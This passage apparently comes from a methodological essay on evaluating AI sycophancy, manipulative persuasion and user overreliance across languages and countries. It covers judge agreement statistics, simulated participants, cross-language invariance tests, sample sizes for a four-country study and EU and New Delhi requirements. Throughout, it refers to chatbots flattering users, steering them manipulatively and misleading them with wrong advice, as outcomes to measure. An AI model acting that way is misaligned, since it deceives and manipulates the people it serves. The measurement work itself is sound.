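Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The correction matters when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each label a random 95% of replies as refusals, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, but kappa will be 0.

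| | Agreement with native speaker | Kappa with native speaker | Kappa with a second LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.6% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Bengali | 93.4% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 92.8% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Telugu | 78.8% | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Kannada | 94.1% | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For Telugu, the published figures imply a chance agreement (pₑ) of about 0.52, so κ = (0.788 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.56. In all 68 disagreements, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the native speaker labelled it compliance. The judge's refusal rate was therefore 21 percentage points higher than the native speaker's, which would make models look safer in Telugu than they are.

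The second LLM judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the first about as well in Telugu as in the other languages, so comparing the two revealed no problem. But two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

But the native speaker, rather than the judge, may have been wrong. Only one person reviewed each language, and four of the 16 Telugu prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements. Each prompt had 20 replies, so without those four prompts agreement would be 218 out of 240, or 91%, close to the rates in the other languages. Under the judge's instructions, offering a safe alternative counted as a refusal, and the reviewer may have applied this rule differently to a few ambiguous requests. Having a second Telugu speaker review the replies could help settle this.

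### How a judge creates false differences

Whoever was right about Telugu, a judge that makes more mistakes in one language than in another can create differences that don't exist. The rate of sycophancy it reports is

measured rate = f + (h − f) × true rate,

where h is the share of sycophantic replies that the judge catches and f is the share of innocent replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose the judge catches 95% of sycophantic replies in both English and Telugu, but wrongly flags 5% of innocent replies in English and 25% in Telugu. Two invented models behave in exactly the same way in both languages.

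| | True rate in both languages | Measured in English | Measured in Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 23% | 39% |
| Model Y | 40% | 41% | 53% |
| Gap between models | 20 points | 18 points | 14 points |

Model X seems to be 16 points more sycophantic in Telugu than in English, but the judge accounts for all of that difference. The formula has the same form as the one for a questionnaire item, with f as the intercept and h − f as the loading. Comparing two models within one language removes f, but the measured gap between the models still shrinks more in Telugu than in English.

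The judge will rank the two models correctly only if it makes the same kinds of mistake about both, and it could easily make different ones. For example, if it misclassifies Telugu honorifics as grovelling, it will wrongly flag more replies from whichever model writes more formally.

Garg and colleagues' main result is less vulnerable to this problem because they compare the same model in the same language, with and without a mention of the test. Overcounting refusals would affect both conditions, though it could still make the effect look smaller than it is.

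Judges probably find refusals easier to recognise than flattery, so high agreement on refusals doesn't show that a judge can score sycophancy in Hindi or Tamil. Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-4o judge the subtler task of deciding which values a reply expressed. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 91% across five languages and two kinds of value, even though the researchers had curated the replies to represent different values. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, so a judge that is right 85% of the time might miss flattery in one language and see too much of it in another.

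Developers also use LLM judges for training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values they expected to favour agreement, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. The result suggests that a developer who adapts a judge to a culture that prizes harmony could unintentionally make a model slightly more sycophantic there.

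### Simulated participants

Replacing participants with language models would make it cheap to run an experiment in any country. Akbulut and colleagues had a model play the participant in some conversations about public policy. They gave it high or low expertise and made it more or less resistant to the AI's suggestions, but didn't give it a nationality. The table shows how many of the persuading model's replies contained a manipulative cue.

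| | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulations gave the right order but more than doubled both rates. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the higher rates mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants talk. They instructed the simulated participants to take an interest in the arguments and ask follow-up questions, which a paid participant in a hurry might not do. They also note that they could prompt the persuading model more aggressively when no real person was at risk, so some of the gap may come from the prompting rather than the simulated participants.

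These simulations may be good enough to find out which instructions make a model more manipulative, but a regulator couldn't use them to learn how often real users encounter manipulation. The gap between simulated and real conversations could also differ between countries, and researchers can't detect that from simulations alone.

### Personas as predictors of susceptibility

Researchers have also tried to predict who will be misled. In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) had three models play a rural, urban, female, male, young or old person and judge whether rumours were true after reading arguments for and against them. The correlation between the models' answers and those of real people from the same groups was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.12 for a Llama model and 0.03 for a Qwen model.

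Borah and colleagues conclude that the personas closely reflect human patterns, but this seems too strong. Two of the three models barely matched people. Only two people from each group read the arguments, so a difference between rural and urban participants might just be a difference between a few individuals. The people also read arguments written by a model, while the personas read arguments written by people. And a model may predict that a rural person will believe a rumour only because it has learned a stereotype, even when the prediction is correct.

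None of those personas had a nationality. *Which Humans?* (2023) gives reason to doubt that models would represent people outside the West well. Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to psychological questions with data from people in many countries. GPT's answers most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies, and the resemblance was weaker the more culturally distant a country was from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70.

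Atari and colleagues tested the model's usual answers. Telling a model which country to represent might reduce the problem, but in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), models that were given each person's country still made people in different countries too similar. Researchers gave several models facts about real people, including their country, income and health, and had them predict each person's satisfaction with life. After accounting for the other facts, real differences between countries ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The differences the models predicted mostly stayed between −0.5 and +0.5, and a Llama model's stayed within 0.2 of zero.

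Newer models may do better, and researchers could test this with *SimBench* (2025), which measures how well models simulate groups of people. It includes the DICES ratings and records whether each rater was American or Indian.

Flattening is especially harmful in a study of whether results generalise. Suppose a chatbot moves real people's opinions by 4 points in one country and 12 in another. If simulated participants show only a third of the real difference between countries, the effects will appear to be 6.7 and 9.3 points, and a researcher might conclude that the result generalises fairly well. Life satisfaction is a survey answer, not a response to persuasion, so models may flatten differences in persuasion by a different amount. Measuring that amount would require running the same persuasion experiment with real and simulated people in several countries.

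## Designing an evaluation whose results can be compared across cultures

An experiment with real people in several countries is worth running only if its scores mean the same thing in each country. Researchers have checked this for a few AI evaluations, mostly quizzes and questionnaires given to models, and for some surveys of people's trust in AI. None of these checks covers a sycophancy, persuasion or overreliance test, but the results suggest where such a test is likely to go wrong.

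### Invariance tests on models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to the answers of about 100 open language models on two tests that other teams had translated from English. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU has 400 exam questions in seven. For each item, they estimated difficulty, discrimination and a guessing parameter, which is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right.

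The table shows how similar the order of the items was across languages, measured by Kendall's W. A value of 1 means that the order was the same in every language. If the orders were unrelated, W would average about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU, by subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

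Discrimination was the least consistent across languages. It corresponds to the loadings, which have to be equal for comparing effects. In at least one subject area, its values matched across languages no better than chance. When the researchers refitted the models on separate halves of their sample, the values agreed strongly within each language, so noisy estimates don't seem to be the reason.

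The researchers also tested for differential item functioning relative to English. Models are worse at everything in some languages, so nearly every item gets harder. To correct for this, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as an anchor, and subtracted the anchor's shift in difficulty from that of every other item. If the anchor items were 0.8 units harder in Swahili and another item was 2.3 units harder, the remaining 1.5 units would be specific to that item.

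On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items tested and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items functioned differently from their English versions. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. If a model would otherwise have had an even chance of answering an affected item correctly, the difference shifted that chance by about 38 percentage points. Tests like SycEval, which begin with a question that has a known answer, could easily have the same problem when translated.

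Model rankings were more stable. Dhar and colleagues used the simplest item response model and data from one language to choose half the items, and those items ranked models in another language much as the full test did. The typical correlation was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU.

Didenko and colleagues found similarly stable rankings for cultural values. They gave 11 models the same 224 scenarios in English and Russian, and the models' rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.82. Changing the language moved a model's score by only about 3% of the scale on average, while changing the topic or the model's role could move it by more than 20%. Models chose the secular or more liberal option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. An evaluator who tested advice in one country and agentic tasks in another could therefore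 mistake the effect of the model's role for a cultural difference.

The order of the options may account for some of the stability. The team could automatically identify the secular or liberal option in 141 cases. It came second in 129 of them, and the order stayed fixed. A model slightly more likely to pick the second option would therefore score high in both languages. The team's pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the surviving records don't show how many items or models it covered.

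### Human questionnaires for models

*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 21 psychological questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest gap was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. These are differences between averages, so they can't show whether a model expresses more religious feeling in Arabic or the translation makes the statements easier to endorse.

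*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models in Chinese and English. Changing the language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the two versions comparable. The models also gave no valid answer to 17.16% of the questions in English and 9.48% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34% and 6%. An average over the answered questions so covers different questions in each language, and a sycophancy score would have the same problem if the model refused more prompts in one language.

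Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests altogether. In their comparison, the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness, had a loading of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in the model's.

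Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and others that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agreed with statements describing a trait tended to disagree with statements describing its opposite (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other too (0.61 to 0.81). A model's questionnaire score may therefore mostly reflect how readily it agrees with statements, and a difference between its scores in two languages may mostly reflect a difference in that readiness.

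I think this objection is weaker against sycophancy benchmarks, because their designers wrote them for models and usually score behaviour instead of self-descriptions. But Sühr and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled what population of models a test is supposed to describe, and that problem does apply to these benchmarks.

### Many people, or one model in many languages

A test that works the same way for different groups of people may not work the same way for one model in different languages.

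Researchers can use the standard methods when they study people, because each group has hundreds of respondents. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, tested a 22-item questionnaire on trust in AI with 700 Chinese and 726 American adults. The loadings were equal across the two countries, but the researchers had to let the intercepts of the items they had flagged differ between countries before the rest were equal. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) describes a similar series of tests by nationality for a scale of problematic AI use.

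Scalar invariance becomes harder to establish with more countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applied the alignment method to ratings of scientists from up to 56 countries and regions. In this method, R² is a measure of invariance, and its ideal value is 1. The paper cites a warning that an R² of 0.80 for the intercepts already makes even approximate invariance very unlikely.

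A model asked the same question 100 times is still only one respondent. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of their 60 questions because GPT-4's answers never varied. Dhar and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each model as one respondent, but all their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the question difficulties they estimated may not hold for a large commercial model.

A developer testing one model therefore has to rely more on checking the items. Fluent speakers can confirm that each translated prompt has the same correct answer and puts the same pressure on the model. They can also remove items that gave odd results across many other models.

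When people talk to a live model, a difference in results between countries could come from the users or the model. For example, if a chatbot misleads more people in Brazil than in Britain, Brazilian users may respond to it differently, or the model may behave differently in Portuguese.

### What a four-country study has to show

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant's mistakes mislead people in Brazil, India and Japan as much as in the UK. The study below is invented, but it uses realistic numbers.

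Each participant answers 20 questions about everyday matters such as loans and food safety. In the AI condition, an assistant recommends an answer to every question, and ten of its recommendations are wrong. The outcome is the percentage of those ten questions on which the participant gives the assistant's wrong answer. Participants in the control condition see no recommendations, and the researchers count how often these participants choose the same wrong answers.

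Before collecting any data, the team has to decide what it means by "generalise". Here, it means that the treatment effect is similar across countries, and the team treats a gap of less than 5 percentage points between two countries' effects as too small to matter. Equal outcome levels would be the wrong goal, because people in one country may know less about loans with or without the assistant.

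The team also asks participants how much they trust the assistant, but reports their answers separately. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) recommends distinguishing between trust, reliance and dependency.

### Interviews and questions

Before writing the questions, researchers interview perhaps 15 people in each country about how they use advice from a chatbot. People in one country may treat its answer to a question about a loan as final, while people in another may discuss it with their bank before deciding. An experiment that makes participants decide alone and at once would then overstate reliance in the second country.

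Sun and colleagues found such interviews useful. They started with 63 items from existing questionnaires and got nine more, which didn't fit any of the existing ones, from 12 interviews and two focus groups. But their interviewees averaged 26 years old, while the Americans in their final survey averaged 42, so the interviews may have missed what older people think about AI. A team should choose interviewees who resemble its future participants.

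Next, the team has to choose between translating the same questions for every country and adapting them. Translation keeps the task constant, but British questions about mortgages may make little sense elsewhere. Adapted questions are more natural, but the team then can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the people or from the material, as in the election experiments.

A reasonable compromise is to use both shared and local questions. Twelve of the 20 questions, such as how much interest a loan accumulates in two years, have the same content and correct answer everywhere. The other eight concern local products and rules. The assistant gives wrong answers to half the questions in each set.

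All four versions include the same core questions, so their results can be compared. If wrong advice shifts Indians' answers by 6 points and Britons' by 12 on the core questions, the two groups differ on identical material. If it also shifts Indians' answers by 12 points on the local questions, Indians are easier to mislead about familiar things than about the core material, and a test that used only translated questions would have understated the risk.

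### The pilot

In the pilot, 300 people per country answer the core questions without the assistant. For each question, researchers compare people from different countries who did equally well on the other core questions.

One question might be how long cooked rice is safe to leave out. Many Japanese households keep rice warm in a cooker for hours, so some participants may think of that instead. If 70% of British participants with a middling score answer correctly, compared with 45% of Japanese participants with the same score, the team should reword the question or remove it from the core.

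*Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) took this step when comparing two language versions of a survey on AI agents. It flagged two items that worked differently between the versions, then refitted the model with those items free to differ. The estimates for the remaining items hardly changed. The paper advises anyone comparing the two versions to let the flagged items differ or leave them out.

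Only 232 people answered the English version of that survey, and small samples miss moderate bias. Even a simple comparison of two groups of 300 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 11 percentage points or more, assuming about half of each group answers correctly. The pilot can also flag differences that aren't real. With 12 core questions and three comparisons with the UK, about two of the 36 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Researchers should therefore look at the size of each difference and ask local speakers to explain it before discarding any question.

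A question can also be equally hard in two countries while the assistant's wrong answer is more tempting in one of them. The pilot won't detect this because it has no assistant. The team should therefore report the difference between countries on each question in the main study, to show whether one or two questions produced most of the gap.

### The assistant, the control group and the raters

The team writes the assistant's replies in advance and translates them, so that participants everywhere get the same advice and any differences in the results come from how people respond to it. A separate automated test can measure how often the live model gives wrong advice in each language. Letting participants talk to the live model would be more realistic, but it would mix differences in how people respond with differences in the advice they get.

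Each country needs its own control group, with participants randomly assigned within that country. If the Indian control group came from a student panel and the Indian AI group came from a crowd-work site, the two groups might differ before anyone used the assistant.

The translated replies also have to sound equally certain, because hedges differ in strength between English and Japanese. Raters in each country score the replies for certainty from 1 to 7, along with a shared set of examples that state a probability, such as "I am 95% certain that it's B". These examples serve the same purpose as anchoring vignettes. If British raters give that sentence a 6 and Japanese raters give it a 5, a Japanese reply that scores 5 roughly matches an English one that scores 6. The translators can then adjust the wording until the replies match.

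Raters need common examples for other tasks too, such as labelling flattery, but researchers shouldn't always correct for the differences they find. If Brazilian raters find a compliment ordinary and British raters find it excessive, that may be a real difference in norms. A correction makes sense when raters are supposed to apply the same standard, such as when deciding whether a participant's written answer follows the advice.

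### How many people to recruit

Comparing two countries' effects takes far more participants than showing that an effect exists. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d points at the usual 5% significance level, with half the participants in each condition, the total sample has to be about

N = 4 × 7.85 × (25 / d)².

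The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. An effect of 10 points requires 196 people.

The condition-by-country interaction is a difference between two differences. With the sample split between two countries, each of the four averages comes from only a quarter of the participants. The interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall effect, so the required sample is four times as large:

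N = 16 × 7.85 × (25 / d)².

| What the study should detect | Participants, two countries together |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | 196 |
| A 10-point difference between the countries' effects | 785 |
| A 5-point difference between the countries' effects | 3,140 |

Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes about four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about sixteen times. A study with just enough participants to show that a chatbot is persuasive will usually find no significant difference between countries, even when the difference is substantial.

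The four-country study compares Brazil, India and Japan with the UK, so it needs a stricter significance level to allow for three tests. This raises the required sample to about 1,050 people per condition in each country, or 8,400 in total. At $10 per participant, recruitment would cost $84,000, compared with about $2,000 for a study that only tests for a 10-point effect in the UK.

The team chose a 5-point margin in advance because a non-significant interaction doesn't show that the result generalises. With 1,050 people per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two countries' effects extends about 3 points either way. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, the team can conclude that the effects are similar enough.

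### Percentage points or odds ratios

The same odds ratio means a larger change in percentage points at a 50% baseline than at a 10% baseline. A team that chose between odds ratios and percentage points after seeing the data could therefore report whichever result it preferred.

This company uses percentage points. Odds ratios are useful when the baselines are close to 0% or 100%, where a large change in points is impossible. The team should name its chosen scale in a public plan before the study begins, and it can report the other as a check.

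### Reading the results

The table shows some possible results.

| | Control | AI | Effect | Difference from the UK (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22% | 34% | 12 points | |
| Brazil | 30% | 43% | 13 points | +1 (−2 to 4) |
| Japan | 20% | 31% | 11 points | −1 (−4 to 2) |
| India | 36% | 42% | 6 points | −6 (−9 to −3) |

By the company's rule, the British result generalises to Brazil and Japan. In India, the assistant's mistakes mislead people less than in the UK. The effect is also smaller when measured as an odds ratio, at about 1.3 compared with 1.8, so this conclusion doesn't depend on which scale is used.

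Pooling the two conditions, as in Google DeepMind's country tests, would hide this, because Brazil and India would have similar rates of wrong answers (36.5% and 39%).

### Why four countries can't isolate culture

The smaller effect in India may have causes other than Indian culture. India also differs from the UK in income, schooling, language and experience with AI, and the participants may not be representative of the country's population. In Sun and colleagues' final survey, the Chinese participants were ten years younger than the Americans on average, 68% of them were women compared with 52% of the Americans, and they came from a different online panel. Quotas for age, sex and education can reduce such differences, but the countries would still differ in ways other than culture.

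With two countries, any national characteristic on which they differ will perfectly fit the difference in their results. With three, a correlation between the effect and a characteristic such as individualism has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and with four it has to exceed 0.95. A team that tried 20 unrelated characteristics would expect about one to be significant by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 29 countries, and probably more, because neighbouring countries often share a language and a history and so aren't independent.

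Well-chosen comparisons can at least rule out some explanations. The company could randomly assign Indians fluent in both Hindi and English to one of the two languages. If the effect is 6 points in Hindi and 12 in English, language or translation matters more than being Indian. If it is 6 points in both, language is an unlikely explanation for the gap with the UK, at least among bilingual people. Adding an English version in India would take another 2,100 participants. Comparing Brazil with Portugal would hold the language roughly constant.

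The researchers can also measure possible causes in each participant, as Cialdini and Wosinska did with collectivism. If Indian participants who know as much about loans as the British participants show the same effect, knowledge is a plausible explanation for the difference between the countries. This wouldn't prove it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to know about loans.

### When one country is enough

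Many decisions don't require a study of this size. A company comparing two versions of a model during development mostly needs to know which is worse, and rankings seem to hold across cultures better than absolute scores do. It could test both versions in one country and save the larger study for the version it plans to release.

A bad result in one country can also be enough to act on. If an assistant misleads a large share of British users, the company has reason to fix it whether or not it misleads Japanese users. A good result in Britain doesn't show that Japanese users are safe, so the case for testing elsewhere is strongest when a company wants to use a reassuring result from one country to justify a release in others.

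Even then, the company may not need to compare countries with each other. If it will release the assistant only where wrong advice raises the share of wrong answers by less than 20 points, it can test each country separately against that limit. If the true effect is 12 points everywhere, about 210 people per condition give each country a 95% chance of passing, and all four will pass about 81% of the time. This takes roughly 1,700 people instead of 8,400. The smaller study is often enough for a company or regulator with a clear limit, though the larger one is worthwhile for scientists who want to know whether people differ between countries.

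Automated tests are cheaper still, so once a team has checked its translations, it can measure how often a model abandons correct answers in every language. It can then recruit participants where the model does worst or has the most users. This could miss a country where the model behaves well but people are unusually trusting, so the team should include at least one country that it didn't choose for the model's poor performance.

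### Current requirements

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The code's drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of these companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. These companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Sycophancy and overreliance aren't on the list, but companies also have to identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

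artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can take enforcement action, such as requesting access to a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The code's general principles could support testing in several countries. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. By that standard, an English-only manipulation test is hard to defend for a model that people use in all 24 official EU languages. But this principle is broad, and a company could reply that there is no established method yet for comparing manipulation across countries.

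The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 include a clear but non-binding requirement for companies to evaluate their models in multiple languages, according to *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026). Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with Indian companies such as Sarvam.

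A company could presumably meet a commitment to multilingual evaluation by running translated prompts, without recruiting any participants outside its home country. For persuasion and overreliance, regulators could ask companies to publish the treatment effect and its confidence interval separately for each country they test, which would take almost no extra work once the data exist.
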